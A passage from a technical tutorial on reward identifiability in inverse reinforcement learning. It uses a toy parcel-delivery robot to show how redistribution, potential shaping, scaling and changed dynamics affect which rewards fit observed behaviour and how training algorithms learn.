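with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Every state has at least one optimal action, so the largest value of the left-hand side over all actions equals ψ(s). That is the Bellman equation for the best achievable value under R₂, and it has only one solution. So ψ must be that value function, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal ones under R₂ as well as under R₁.

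We can also use this definition to construct rewards by choosing any value function ψ, giving the optimal actions exactly the expected reward it requires, and giving the other actions any smaller expected reward. The corridor reward, which gives 1 for entering the corridor and nothing for a parcel dropped or delivered, comes from choosing ψ(door) = 1 and ψ(corridor) = 0. Redistribution and shaping are special cases of this transformation.

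Finally, a *mask* lets the reward vary freely on a chosen set X of transitions and keeps it fixed elsewhere:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') \quad \text{for all } (s,a,s') \notin X$$

The useful choice for X is the set of unreachable transitions, which lie on no possible path from a starting state. If the building has a basement the robot can't reach from the shelf or the door, rewards there don't change the value of anything the robot can do, so they can't affect its recorded episodes.

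The table applies these changes to the robot's training reward. The "script" reward gives 1 for reaching and for carrying on, whatever the outcome.

| Reward | Parcel | Miss | Wait | Drop | Carry on | Deliver | Change from the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | None |
| Reward for misses | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Redistribution |
| Early payment | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | Shaping |
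| Corridor bonus | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | Shaping |
| Corridor reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Optimality-preserving only |
| Script | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Optimality-preserving only |

All six rewards have the same optimal policy. The first four also have the same Boltzmann policy, for any β.

### What each kind of data determines

Skalse et al. and Skalse and Abate prove exactly how much of the reward each kind of data leaves undetermined, assuming unlimited data, known dynamics and a correct behavioural model.

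| Data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The Q-function, ordinary or soft | Redistribution |
| A Boltzmann or maximum-entropy policy | Redistribution and shaping |
| Trajectories from either of those policies | Redistribution, shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| All optimal actions in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Trajectories from an optimal policy that takes all optimal actions | Optimality-preserving transformations, with the optimal actions in unvisited states free to change |

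The result for Q-functions comes from rearranging the Bellman equation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s')\right] = Q^\star(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^\star(s',a')\right]$$

The right-hand side contains only the Q-function and the dynamics, so together they determine the average reward of every action and nothing else about the reward. The average for carrying on is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. The Q-function distinguishes the training reward from early payment, since delivery has a Q-value of 2 under the training reward and 0 under early payment. Neither the Q-function nor anything computed from it can distinguish a liking for parcels from a liking for misses.

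A policy contains less information than a Q-function. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the softmax, so a Boltzmann policy determines the gaps between Q-values within a state but not their overall level. Shaping changes only that level, lowering every Q-value in state s by Φ(s), so it leaves the policy unchanged. The same is true of a maximum-entropy policy, because shaping also lowers the soft Q-function by Φ(s).

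The robot's reward function has six degrees of freedom, one for each possible transition. Redistribution between the parcel and the miss leaves one undetermined, and the choice of a potential for each of the three states leaves three more undetermined. Boltzmann behaviour determines the other two, which are the gap between reaching and waiting and the gap between carrying on and dropping.

With β = 5, the robot reaches on 81.8% of its visits to the shelf. The log-odds, ln(0.818/0.182), are 1.5, and dividing by β gives the gap of 0.3 between reaching and waiting. A robot that acts optimally always reaches, whether the gap is 0.3 or 300, so its behaviour shows only that reaching is better than waiting.

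An observer who doesn't know β learns only the ratio of the gaps, here 0.3 to 0.8. This loss is mild because, as Skalse and Abate show, a wrong value of β multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, which doesn't change the optimal policy or the ranking of the other policies.

The result for optimal actions requires the agent to take every optimal action at least sometimes. Without this requirement, an action the agent never takes might be as good as one it does take, so the zero reward fits again. Skalse and colleagues remark that equivalence relations don't describe this looser case well, but the recipe with ψ still works if equality is required only for the actions the agent takes and allowed for others. The looser version is safer for a trained agent that appears to act optimally.

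Trajectories can contain less information than the policy that produced them. A Boltzmann agent eventually tries every action, so its trajectories cover every reachable state, but an optimal agent may never visit some of them. For example, the robot that stopped learning early always drops the parcel at the door. Its records are compatible with a reward of 100 for a corridor delivery if entering the corridor has a large enough negative reward to cancel it. A reward of −90 for entering would be enough, since −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0, which is less than the reward of 1 for dropping the parcel at the door. If the corridor also had a fire alarm, the records wouldn't show whether the robot, once in the corridor, would deliver the parcel or set off the alarm.

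The developers could put the robot in the corridor and watch what it does. But if the robot rarely went there during training, training did little to correct its behaviour there. The extra observations would then come from the states where it is hardest to believe that the robot acts optimally for any objective.

### Calculating the set from a policy

These results can be combined into a single equation. Under each of the three behavioural models, a reward R fits a policy exactly when some function v of states, zero at terminal states, satisfies

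$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s')\right] = g(s,a) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[v(s')\right]$$

for every state and action. The policy determines g, and v is free. Under the Boltzmann model, g(s, a) is (1/β) log(π(a|s)/π(a*|s)), where a* is the agent's most frequent action in s. Under maximum entropy, it is α log π(a|s). Under optimality, it is zero for the optimal actions and any negative number for the others.

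An assessor can therefore build the whole set in three steps:

1. Record the probability of each action in each state and convert it to g.
2. Choose any v, which gives the average reward of every action.
3. Spread each average over the action's possible outcomes in any way that preserves it.

The assessor can test a particular objective, such as "deliver parcels", by writing it as a reward function and checking whether any v solves the equation. The equation is linear in v under the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, so the check is a routine calculation for a small environment.

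Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied the maximum-entropy version in 2021, for rewards on states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability results from finite environments to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as joint angles and motor torques. They work with episodes of fixed length T, no discounting, and rewards and policies that may change from step to step. In that setting, their formula for the optimal policy rearranges to

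$$r_t(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + v_t(s) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[v_{t+1}(s')\right],$$

where $v_{T+1}$ is zero and, in a continuous action space, π is a probability density.

Setting v to zero gives one reward in the set, the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities multiplied by α. For the robot with α = 0.2, which behaves like the Boltzmann robot with β = 5, this reward is −0.04 for reaching, −0.34 for waiting, −0.004 for carrying on, −0.804 for dropping and 0 for delivering. It is higher for actions the robot is more likely to take. Choosing v(shelf) = 0.84, v(door) = 1.804 and v(corridor) = 2 instead gives the training reward, averaged over the outcomes of a reach. Both rewards satisfy the equation, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

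This also means that every policy that gives each action some probability is exactly optimal, in the maximum-entropy sense, for some reward, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the behavioural model is right. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show a related result for a standard form of IRL, which looks for the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best achievable score. If the candidate rewards are the scaled log-probabilities of a class of policies, this method is equivalent to imitating the demonstrator by fitting a policy from that class directly. Anything IRL adds to imitation must therefore come from restricting which rewards are allowed.

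### Why an optimal policy doesn't rank the others

Two rewards can have the same optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by redistribution, shaping and multiplication by a positive constant. Many other transformations also preserve the optimal actions. In every environment except one with a single state and two actions, some rewards have the same optimal actions but rank policies differently.

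The robot has four deterministic policies. The second column of returns below uses a reward that gives −1 for waiting instead of 0.5.

| Policy | Return under the training reward | Return if waiting gives −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, carry on | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Wait, carry on | 1.15 | 0.4 |
| Reach, drop | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait, drop | 0.75 | 0 |

The optimal policy is the same in both columns, but the second- and third-ranked policies swap places. An optimal policy shows which action is best in each state. The ranking of the other policies depends on how a worse action in one state compares with a worse action in another, and an agent that never takes a worse action gives no information about that comparison.

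This matters when the best policy becomes unavailable. Suppose a new safety rule allows the robot to reach at the shelf or use the corridor, but not both. Under the training reward it should give up reaching, and under the alternative it should give up the corridor. The developers couldn't predict which it will do from a million episodes of optimal behaviour, but they could from a Boltzmann robot's behaviour, which shows that the gap at the door is larger than the gap at the shelf.

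### Restricting what the reward can depend on

Much of the ambiguity described so far arises because the reward can depend on the next state. If it depends only on the state and action, each state-action pair has a single reward, so there is nothing to redistribute across next states. Skalse and colleagues point out that the Q-function then determines the reward uniquely.

Shaping is harder to remove. The term γΦ(s') depends on the next state, so when transitions are random, many potentials produce rewards that depend on more than the state and action. Suppose a missed reach sent the robot to the door instead of ending the episode. Shaping with Φ(door) = 1 would then add 0.9 to the reward for a miss and nothing to the reward for a parcel. A reward on states and actions can't separate the two outcomes, but it can add the average, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, to the reward for reaching. Skalse and Abate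 show that any potential is allowed if the added term is γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), which combines shaping with redistribution. So the restriction rules out many potentials when shaping acts alone, but it doesn't shrink the set of average rewards that fit a Boltzmann policy. In the robot's original environment, early payment and the corridor bonus both satisfy the restriction without averaging.

The restriction also turns both objectives, rewarding parcels and rewarding misses, into the same reward of 0.8 for reaching, so it can't settle which one the robot has. This is harmless while the gripper works as it did in training. But if the learned objective concerns outcomes, the single number leaves out which outcome is rewarded, and that would matter if the gripper changed.

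Narrower domains can exclude every reward that fits the behaviour. If the reward could depend only on the current state, the robot would receive the same reward for reaching as for waiting before the episode ended, so no reward would explain why it prefers to reach. Skalse and Abate mention another restriction, to functions that reward only a single transition, which does eliminate shaping. It would also eliminate the robot's training reward, which rewards four transitions. A restriction helps only if the agent's objective satisfies it, and whether it does is usually part of what the assessor of a trained agent wants to find out.

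### Agents trained with an entropy bonus

Developers often add an entropy bonus to the training reward to keep an agent exploring. If the algorithm maximises the discounted sum of reward and bonus, and it converges, the result is by definition the maximum-entropy policy for the training reward, so maximum entropy is the natural behavioural model. Developers also set the bonus's weight, α, so they know the scale of the reward, which an observer of people or animals would have to guess.

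Boltzmann and maximum-entropy policies determine the reward up to the same transformations, but the two models can assign different sets of rewards to the same policy. In the version of the corridor with two equally good delivery doors and α = 1, the soft value of carrying on is 2.42 and the ordinary value is 1.8. A maximum-entropy robot with the training reward carries on 81% of the time. An assessor who mistook it for a Boltzmann robot with β = 1, and who knew that dropping gives a reward of 1 and that only deliveries give reward in the corridor, would conclude that a delivery gives 2.69 instead of 2.

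The error can also reverse the inferred preference. If dropping the parcel gave 2, it would be better than carrying on, which has an ordinary value of 1.8. The maximum-entropy robot would still carry on 60% of the time, because the bonus for having a choice of doors raises the soft value of carrying on above 2. Under the Boltzmann model, this would look like a preference for the corridor. According to Skalse and Abate, the only mistake certain to preserve the inferred ranking of policies under either model is a wrong value for that model's own parameter, β or α.

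Some training algorithms apply the bonus only to the current choice and don't count the randomness of later choices towards its value. Skalse and colleagues note that the Boltzmann policy is connected to this kind of step-by-step bonus, so it is probably the better approximation for these algorithms. An assessor needs to know which version the developers used, and whether they reduced the bonus towards zero before training ended.

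If the deployed robot always takes its most probable action, its behaviour reveals only which action that is. The probabilities inside the network may still contain the gaps, so it is better to read the gaps from the network than to estimate them from the robot's behaviour.

### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Taken literally, the optimality model treats every mistake as optimal, because it assumes that the agent takes only optimal actions. Suppose the robot drops the parcel on 1% of its visits to the door. Under the model, dropping the parcel must be worth exactly as much as carrying on. This rules out the training reward and every other reward without an exact tie between the two actions. Skalse and Abate prove that no departure from this model is safe in general, even for someone who wants only the correct optimal policy. In practice, an assessor has to set a tolerance, either by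 ignoring rare actions or by admitting every reward under which the agent falls only slightly short of optimal.

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes but uses their frequency to infer the gap in value between actions, so the inferred gaps are wrong if the mistakes have another cause. For example, leftover exploration might make the robot take the worse action 1% of the time at both the shelf and the door. Fitting the model with β = 5 would then give a gap of 0.92 in both places, although the gaps under the training reward are 0.3 and 0.8. The model would still identify the better action in each state, which Skalse and Abate show is true whenever the agent takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. But the inferred reward would wrongly rank "wait, carry on" and "reach, drop" as equal.

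Inferred preferences are also fragile when an agent is close to indifferent. With β = 5, the robot would reach 50.1% of the time if reaching were better than waiting by 0.001, and 49.9% if it were worse by the same amount. A tiny disturbance to the policy, from sampling or training, can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. Two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders can produce arbitrarily similar policies. Considering only large rewards doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward arbitrarily large without affecting behaviour.

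A very decisive agent causes the opposite problem. At β = 5, a thousand visits to the door would include about 18 drops, enough to estimate the gap of 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.05. At β = 50, the robot would drop the parcel less than once in 10¹⁷ visits. In theory, the gap can still be calculated from its policy, but no feasible number of recordings would be enough to estimate it, so the assessor would learn no more than from an optimal robot.

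Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give finite-data guarantees that take this into account. For maximum-entropy IRL with rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. They scale the error in each direction by how strongly the demonstrations constrain it, so error in a direction that behaviour doesn't constrain counts as zero. The guarantee still holds if no reward in the class explains the behaviour, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting reward in the class, which may not resemble what the agent pursues.

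## Checking whether training treats equivalent rewards alike

Early payment, which gives 1.8 for entering the corridor and nothing for the delivery, has the same optimal policy as the delivery robot's training reward, so the developers could have trained on it instead. If both rewards would have produced the same robot, the fact that the developers used one of them is no reason to think that the robot pursues that one and not the other, but if they would have produced different robots, the training history may be some evidence of which reward the robot pursues.

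IRL theorems leave out the learning algorithm, so an assessor has to work out how each kind of change to the reward affects learning.

### Potential shaping

Developers often add extra rewards to a task whose main reward is rare so that the agent gets feedback sooner, but this can go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. Potential shaping prevents this because a loop ends at the same potential where it began, so circling earns no extra reward.

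Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the general guarantee in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. If the added reward has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies, because shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount. They also proved a converse, that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when you know neither the dynamics nor the original reward. Other changes that preserve optimality exist, but constructing them requires that knowledge.

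The theorem says where learning should end, but not how it gets there. For Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out the effect exactly. After each move, the algorithm adjusts one entry, with learning rate η:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

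One learner receives the shaped reward, and another receives the original reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both tables have changed by the same amounts so far, the next update includes γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for both learners, through the reward for the first and through the table entries for the second. The brackets in their updates are therefore equal, and by induction they stay equal. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so both learners choose actions with the same probabilities. This holds for any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, including softmax and ε-greedy exploration, which takes the action with the highest Q-value except for an occasional random one.

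Shaping therefore influences Q-learning as much as the starting values do. With enough exploration and a suitably decreasing learning rate, Q-learning converges to the optimal policy from any starting values, but those values can greatly affect how long it takes. Wiewiora notes that when they are below the optimum, the time to find a goal can be exponential in the number of states and actions, while optimistic values keep it polynomial in deterministic environments.

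Suppose the delivery robot uses Q-learning with η = 0.1. It has already learned that dropping the parcel is worth 1, and its other Q-values start at zero. Under the training reward, the value of a delivery must build up in the corridor before it spreads back to the door, so the robot needs 19 trips before its estimate for carrying on exceeds 1, compared with 8 trips under early payment. If it explores at random on 5% of its steps, it enters the corridor on about one door visit in 40, or about 12 times in 500 visits. If training stopped after 500 visits, the robot would usually drop the parcel under the training reward and carry on under early payment, even though the two rewards have the same optimal policy.

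### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. They raise the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{\,j-t} r_j$$

Under shaping, the potentials along the rest of the episode cancel, so the return from time t becomes G_t − Φ(s_t). The gradient changes only by the average of −∇log π(a_t | s_t) Φ(s_t). In any given state, Φ is a constant, and the remaining average is zero:

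$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

So the exact gradient is the same for both rewards, for every policy and at every stage of training. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) give this proof in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* and point out that the potential acts as a *baseline*, a quantity subtracted from the return that changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average.

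The change in noise can be large. If the robot at the shelf is equally likely to reach or wait, and its policy's only parameter is the log-odds of reaching, a gradient estimate from one episode has an average of 0.075 and a variance of 0.126. Setting Φ(shelf) to 0.8 lowers the variance to 0.026, and setting Φ(shelf) to 3 raises the variance to 1.40, while the average stays the same. Gupta and colleagues show that in one-step problems, a potential more than twice as large as every reward in the state always increases the variance. They warn that this can happen when developers use the optimal value function as the potential while the agent's policy is still poor.

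Most practical algorithms score an action before the full return is known. They train a *critic*, a network that estimates the value function V, and score the action by r + γV(s') − V(s), where the critic's estimate replaces the later rewards. This is called bootstrapping. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that bootstrapping biases the gradient whenever the critic is wrong, and a critic is always wrong at first. A critic that starts at zero and receives the shaped reward gives actions the same scores as one that starts at Φ and receives the original reward, much as in Q-learning.

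This can reverse the robot's update. If the critic starts at zero, the estimates under the training reward are 0 for carrying on and 1 for dropping, so the first updates favour dropping. If the reward is given early, the estimates are 1.8 and 1, so the first updates favour carrying on, as the exact gradient does under either reward. The critic's error under the training reward shrinks as it trains on deliveries, but by then the robot may rarely enter the corridor.

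When episodes are truncated, shaping can change even the optimal policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that if an episode of N steps ends in state s_N, shaping changes the return by γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0), where γ is the discount factor. The agent's actions can affect the first term because they influence which state the episode ends in. In the paper's counterexample, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Shaping makes the second state preferable for any discount factor above 10/99.

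Developers who cut episodes off at a time limit can make this mistake without noticing, because the last state isn't a terminal state of the task. If a limit stopped the robot's episodes after one step, early payment would give it 1.8 for entering the corridor, and the episode would end before the 1.8 was subtracted. The robot would therefore carry on, whereas under the training reward it would drop the parcel. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, which here reduces the reward for entering the corridor to 0, so both rewards again favor dropping the parcel.

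### Experiments on shaping in deep reinforcement learning

The cleanest test only adds a constant to the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, added b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to the reward for every move between such states. This changes neither the optimal policy nor the potential's ordering of states.

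The first experiments used Q-learning in a grid world, where the agent had to reach the opposite corner and the potential measured its distance from the goal. They used γ = 0.95 and starting Q-values of −1, 0 and 1, with five runs of each combination. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, just one value of the shift b for each starting value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. This is because the first update raises an action's Q-value only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value, which is 0.05 for a starting value of 1. A shift that doesn't match this threshold can lower the Q-values of good moves or raise those of bad ones.

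The effect persisted with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up speed by rocking between two hills, and each step gives a reward of −1. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential and trained ten agents for each shift. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step, shifts of zero or below beat training without shaping, while positive shifts left performance near zero.

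A larger experiment, in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), shows the role of exploration. It trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. The original reward was 1 per step once the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. For the shaped reward, a vision language model picked the image closer to the goal from each pair, and a network learned a potential from these choices. The arms were trained with SAC, an algorithm with learned critics and an entropy bonus, and each setting was run five times.

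With the original reward, many runs never reached the goal and finished with a return of zero, while those that reached it by chance soon learned the optimal policy. With shaping, all runs on the button and window tasks approached the optimal policy within 200,000 steps. Learning was slower and less reliable on the kitchen tasks, though still better than without shaping. In another test, a door-opening task with 20 runs per setting, the researchers replaced the language model with a labeller whose accuracy they controlled. Even when every label was wrong, the shaped agents started badly but eventually did better than the unshaped ones. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the extra rewards improved exploration even when they were misleading.

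Shaping doesn't always help. In *RECREG* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning under safety constraints, automated potential shaping made one algorithm slightly unstable in a grid world and left it with a suboptimal policy. With another algorithm, training collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

These results are strong evidence that equivalent rewards can train agents of very different competence. They are weaker evidence about objectives, because the experimenters measured return and didn't test what the successful agents were pursuing. Two training runs that reach the same optimal policy in different ways might still produce agents with different objectives.

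### Redistribution and noise

Successor redistribution keeps the expected reward of every action, so it does not change exact Q-values or exact policy gradients. But a learning algorithm learns from individual outcomes. Under the training reward, a reach gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, for a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Under the reward for misses, it gives 4 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 2.56, which is 16 times as large.

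To learn that reaching is better than waiting, the robot must detect a gap of 0.3. It needs about 7 reaches under the training reward, and about 114 under the reward for misses, for the gap to be twice the standard error of the average. The shape of the noise also affects learning. If the robot tried reaching five times and then committed to whichever action had the better average, it would wrongly choose waiting 6% of the time under the training reward and 33% of the time under the reward for misses, the chance of five reaches without a miss.

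With more data and a small learning rate, this difference fades. It wouldn't fade for an algorithm that responds to something other than the average. For example, some implementations clip rewards between −1 and 1 to keep updates stable. Clipping reduces the reward of 4 to 1, which lowers the average for reaching to 0.2. Waiting then becomes optimal, and more training only makes the robot more certain to wait.

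### Scaling the reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant preserves the optimal policy and the ranking of the others. With an entropy bonus, however, it changes which policy maximizes the training objective. Multiplying the reward by 5 has the same effect on the policy as dividing the bonus's weight α by 5. With α = 1, multiplying the reward by 5 would raise the fully trained robot's probability of reaching from 57% to 82%.

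Clipping can make the optimal policy depend on the scale of the reward. If the developers clip the training reward at 1, a corridor delivery gives 1 instead of 2, carrying on is worth 0.9, and the robot should drop the parcel. If they first halve every reward, none exceeds 1, so clipping has no effect and the robot should carry on.

Scaling the reward changes the size of each update, even without a bonus or clipping. An exact gradient keeps its direction and grows by the same factor as the reward, which is harmless if the developers reduce the step size to match. If they don't, early luck can decide the outcome. Suppose the robot is equally likely to drop the parcel at the door or carry on, uses a step size of 1, and drops the parcel on its first visit. Its probability of carrying on falls to 38%. With rewards ten times as large, it falls to 0.7%, and the robot may not reach the corridor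 for a long time. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, remove most of this effect, but they don't restore the balance between the reward and the entropy bonus.

Rescaling the reward doesn't affect how tabular Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration chooses actions if all its values start at zero, because every estimate is scaled by the same factor. With other starting values, rescaling can affect its choices. For example, a starting value of 1 underestimates the value of carrying on under the training reward, but overestimates it if the developers divide that reward by ten.

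### Changes that preserve only the optimum

The remaining optimality-preserving transformations keep the best action in each state but can change how much better it is than the alternatives. Learning depends on these gaps, so when they change, even exact learning takes a different path.

Suppose the developers changed the reward for waiting from 0.5 to −1 and the reward for dropping from 1 to 1.7. Reaching and carrying on would still be optimal, but the gap at the shelf would grow from 0.3 to 1.8, and the gap at the door would shrink from 0.8 to 0.1. Suppose exact gradient ascent adjusts the log-odds of each choice separately, starting from even odds and taking small steps that add up to 10. It gives these policies:

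| Reward | Probability of reaching | Probability of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 67% | 83% |
| Waiting gives −1, dropping gives 1.7 | 93% | 56% |

With unlimited training, all four probabilities would approach 100%. If training stops here, the robot is better at the door under one reward and better at the shelf under the other. A network too small to represent the optimal policy could have the same problem however long it trains, because the best policy it can represent depends on how the reward ranks suboptimal policies. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that preserving the whole ranking of policies may be wiser than preserving only the optimal policy when the learning algorithm isn't guaranteed to find that policy.

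Preserving the optimum can also make learning harder. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and that bonus can distract them from the game. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three existing methods for modifying such a bonus so that it doesn't change the optimal policy. None of them outperformed the unmodified bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. One method lets the agent collect the bonus throughout an episode, then subtracts it all at the last step, scaled up to undo the discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus from 1,000 steps earlier is subtracted at about 23,000 times its original size, which is probably hard for a critic to learn from. Their own method did better by correcting the bonus only where it would change which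 actions are optimal.

The table separates exact learning, in which the algorithm computes every average without error, from learning with samples, networks and a limited budget.

| Change to the reward | Optimal policy | Exact learning | Practical learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same | Same policy gradient; Q-learning behaves as if it had other starting values | Different noise, critic errors and exploration; truncation can change the policy |
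| Successor redistribution | Same, under the training dynamics | Same | Different noise; clipping can change the policy |
| Positive scaling | Same, unless there is an entropy bonus | Same gradient direction, different step size; with a bonus, a different final policy | Depends on step size, starting values and clipping |
| Other optimality-preserving changes | Same | Different path to the same optimum | May stop at a different policy |

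### Rewards that training never samples

Changing the reward for a transition that never occurs in training has no effect on an algorithm that learns only from sampled transitions. The algorithm never receives that reward, so with the same random seed it would produce exactly the same network weights whatever the reward was. Unlike the guarantee for shaping, this doesn't depend on exact gradients or unlimited data. It can fail only if the algorithm uses the reward function in some other way, such as by planning over imagined transitions.

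Suppose the developers worry about jammed hatches and add a penalty of 100 to the reward function for leaving a parcel at one. If the hatch works throughout training, the penalty has no effect, and replacing it with a bonus of 100 would produce exactly the same robot. The robot might still avoid jammed hatches, but only because of how its network generalises from the rewards it did receive, which are the same in both cases.

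Rare events are nearly as likely to be absent from training as impossible ones. A jam that happens once in a million episodes has a 90% chance of never happening in a run of 100,000. An agent that explores poorly can also miss events that would be common for a competent agent. In the robot-arm experiments by Müller and Kudenko, agents in the unshaped runs that never reached the goal received a reward of zero at every step, so they were in effect trained on the zero reward, whatever reward the developers had assigned to success.

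The documented reward is therefore only one of many that would have produced the same agent. The penalty for jammed hatches had no effect on what the robot learned, so developers can't cite it as a reason to expect the robot to avoid jammed hatches. To find out which parts of the reward did have an effect, an assessor needs both the reward function and the record of transitions sampled in training.

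## Predicting behaviour when the dynamics or the discount rate changes

Suppose the developers fit the delivery robot with a better gripper, which picks up a parcel 95% of the time instead of 80%. If the robot has the training reward, reaching is now worth 0.95 and waiting is still worth 0.5, so it reaches as before. If it has the reward for misses, which gives 0 for a parcel and 4 for a miss, reaching is worth only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so it waits. In training, each action had the same expected reward under both reward functions, so the developers could not have predicted which of these would happen from any record of the robot's training behaviour.

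Successor redistribution does not affect behaviour while the dynamics stay the same, and potential shaping does not affect it while the discount rate stays the same. If the dynamics or the discount rate changes, objectives that fit the same observed behaviour can lead to different behaviour.

### How new dynamics free the reward

Let P be the training dynamics and P' the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that an assessor can take any reward R₁, choose any number ℓ(s, a) for each action in each state, and find a second reward R₂ with two properties:

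$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\left[R_2(s,a,s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\left[R_1(s,a,s')\right] \quad \text{for every } s, a,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P'}\left[R_2(s,a,s')\right] = \ell(s,a) \quad \text{wherever } P' \text{ differs from } P.$$

The first line means that R₂ is a redistribution of R₁, so both produce the same behaviour in training. The second means that the expected reward of any affected action can be anything at all under the new dynamics. The proof is short:

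1. Take an action whose next-state probabilities have changed. Write the old probabilities as a vector p, the new ones as a vector p', and the unknown rewards for the possible next states as a vector x. The two conditions are then p · x = c and p' · x = ℓ, where c is the old expected reward.
2. Neither probability vector is a multiple of the other. If p' were k times p, adding up the entries on each side would give 1 = k, and the probabilities would not have changed.
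3. Two linear equations with independent coefficients always have a solution, so a suitable x exists.
4. Repeat this for every action whose probabilities have changed, and leave the other rewards alone.

With two outcomes, we can write the solution down. If the gripper's success rate goes from p to p', the rewards must satisfy

$$R(\text{parcel}) - R(\text{miss}) = \frac{\ell - c}{p' - p}.$$

For the value of reaching to fall from 0.8 to 0.2 when the success rate rises from 80% to 95%, the reward for a success must be 4 lower than the reward for a miss (−0.6/0.15 = −4), as it is in the reward function that rewards misses.

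The smaller the change in the gripper's success rate, the larger the difference in rewards needed to change the robot's behaviour. If the success rate rises from 80% to 81%, the robot switches to waiting only if the reward for a miss exceeds the reward for a parcel by more than 30. Rewards of −6 for a parcel and 28 for a miss meet this condition, since they average 0.8 at the old success rate and 0.46 at the new one, just below the 0.5 for waiting. If the rate rises only to 80.1%, the difference must exceed 300. The theorem allows such objectives, but few people would expect a robot trained to fetch parcels to acquire one.

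Extreme numbers are unnecessary if the new dynamics produce an outcome that never occurred in training. Suppose the new gripper never misses but crushes the parcel 20% of the time. A crushed parcel had probability zero in training, so its reward could be anything. If that reward is 0, reaching is worth 0.8 and the robot reaches, but if it is −2, reaching is worth 0.4 and the robot waits.

Removing noise can also reverse a preference. Skalse and Abate describe a grid in which the agent slips. When it tries to move right, it lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for every move that ends further right and −1 for every move that ends further left. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed on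 the left. With slipping, both rewards average 1 for choosing right, −1 for choosing left, and 0 for up or down. Without slipping, an agent with the first reward goes right and an agent with the second goes left. Skalse and colleagues point out that developers face this problem when they learn a reward in a simulator and use it on a real machine, because the dynamics usually differ a little.

### How different the compatible objectives can be

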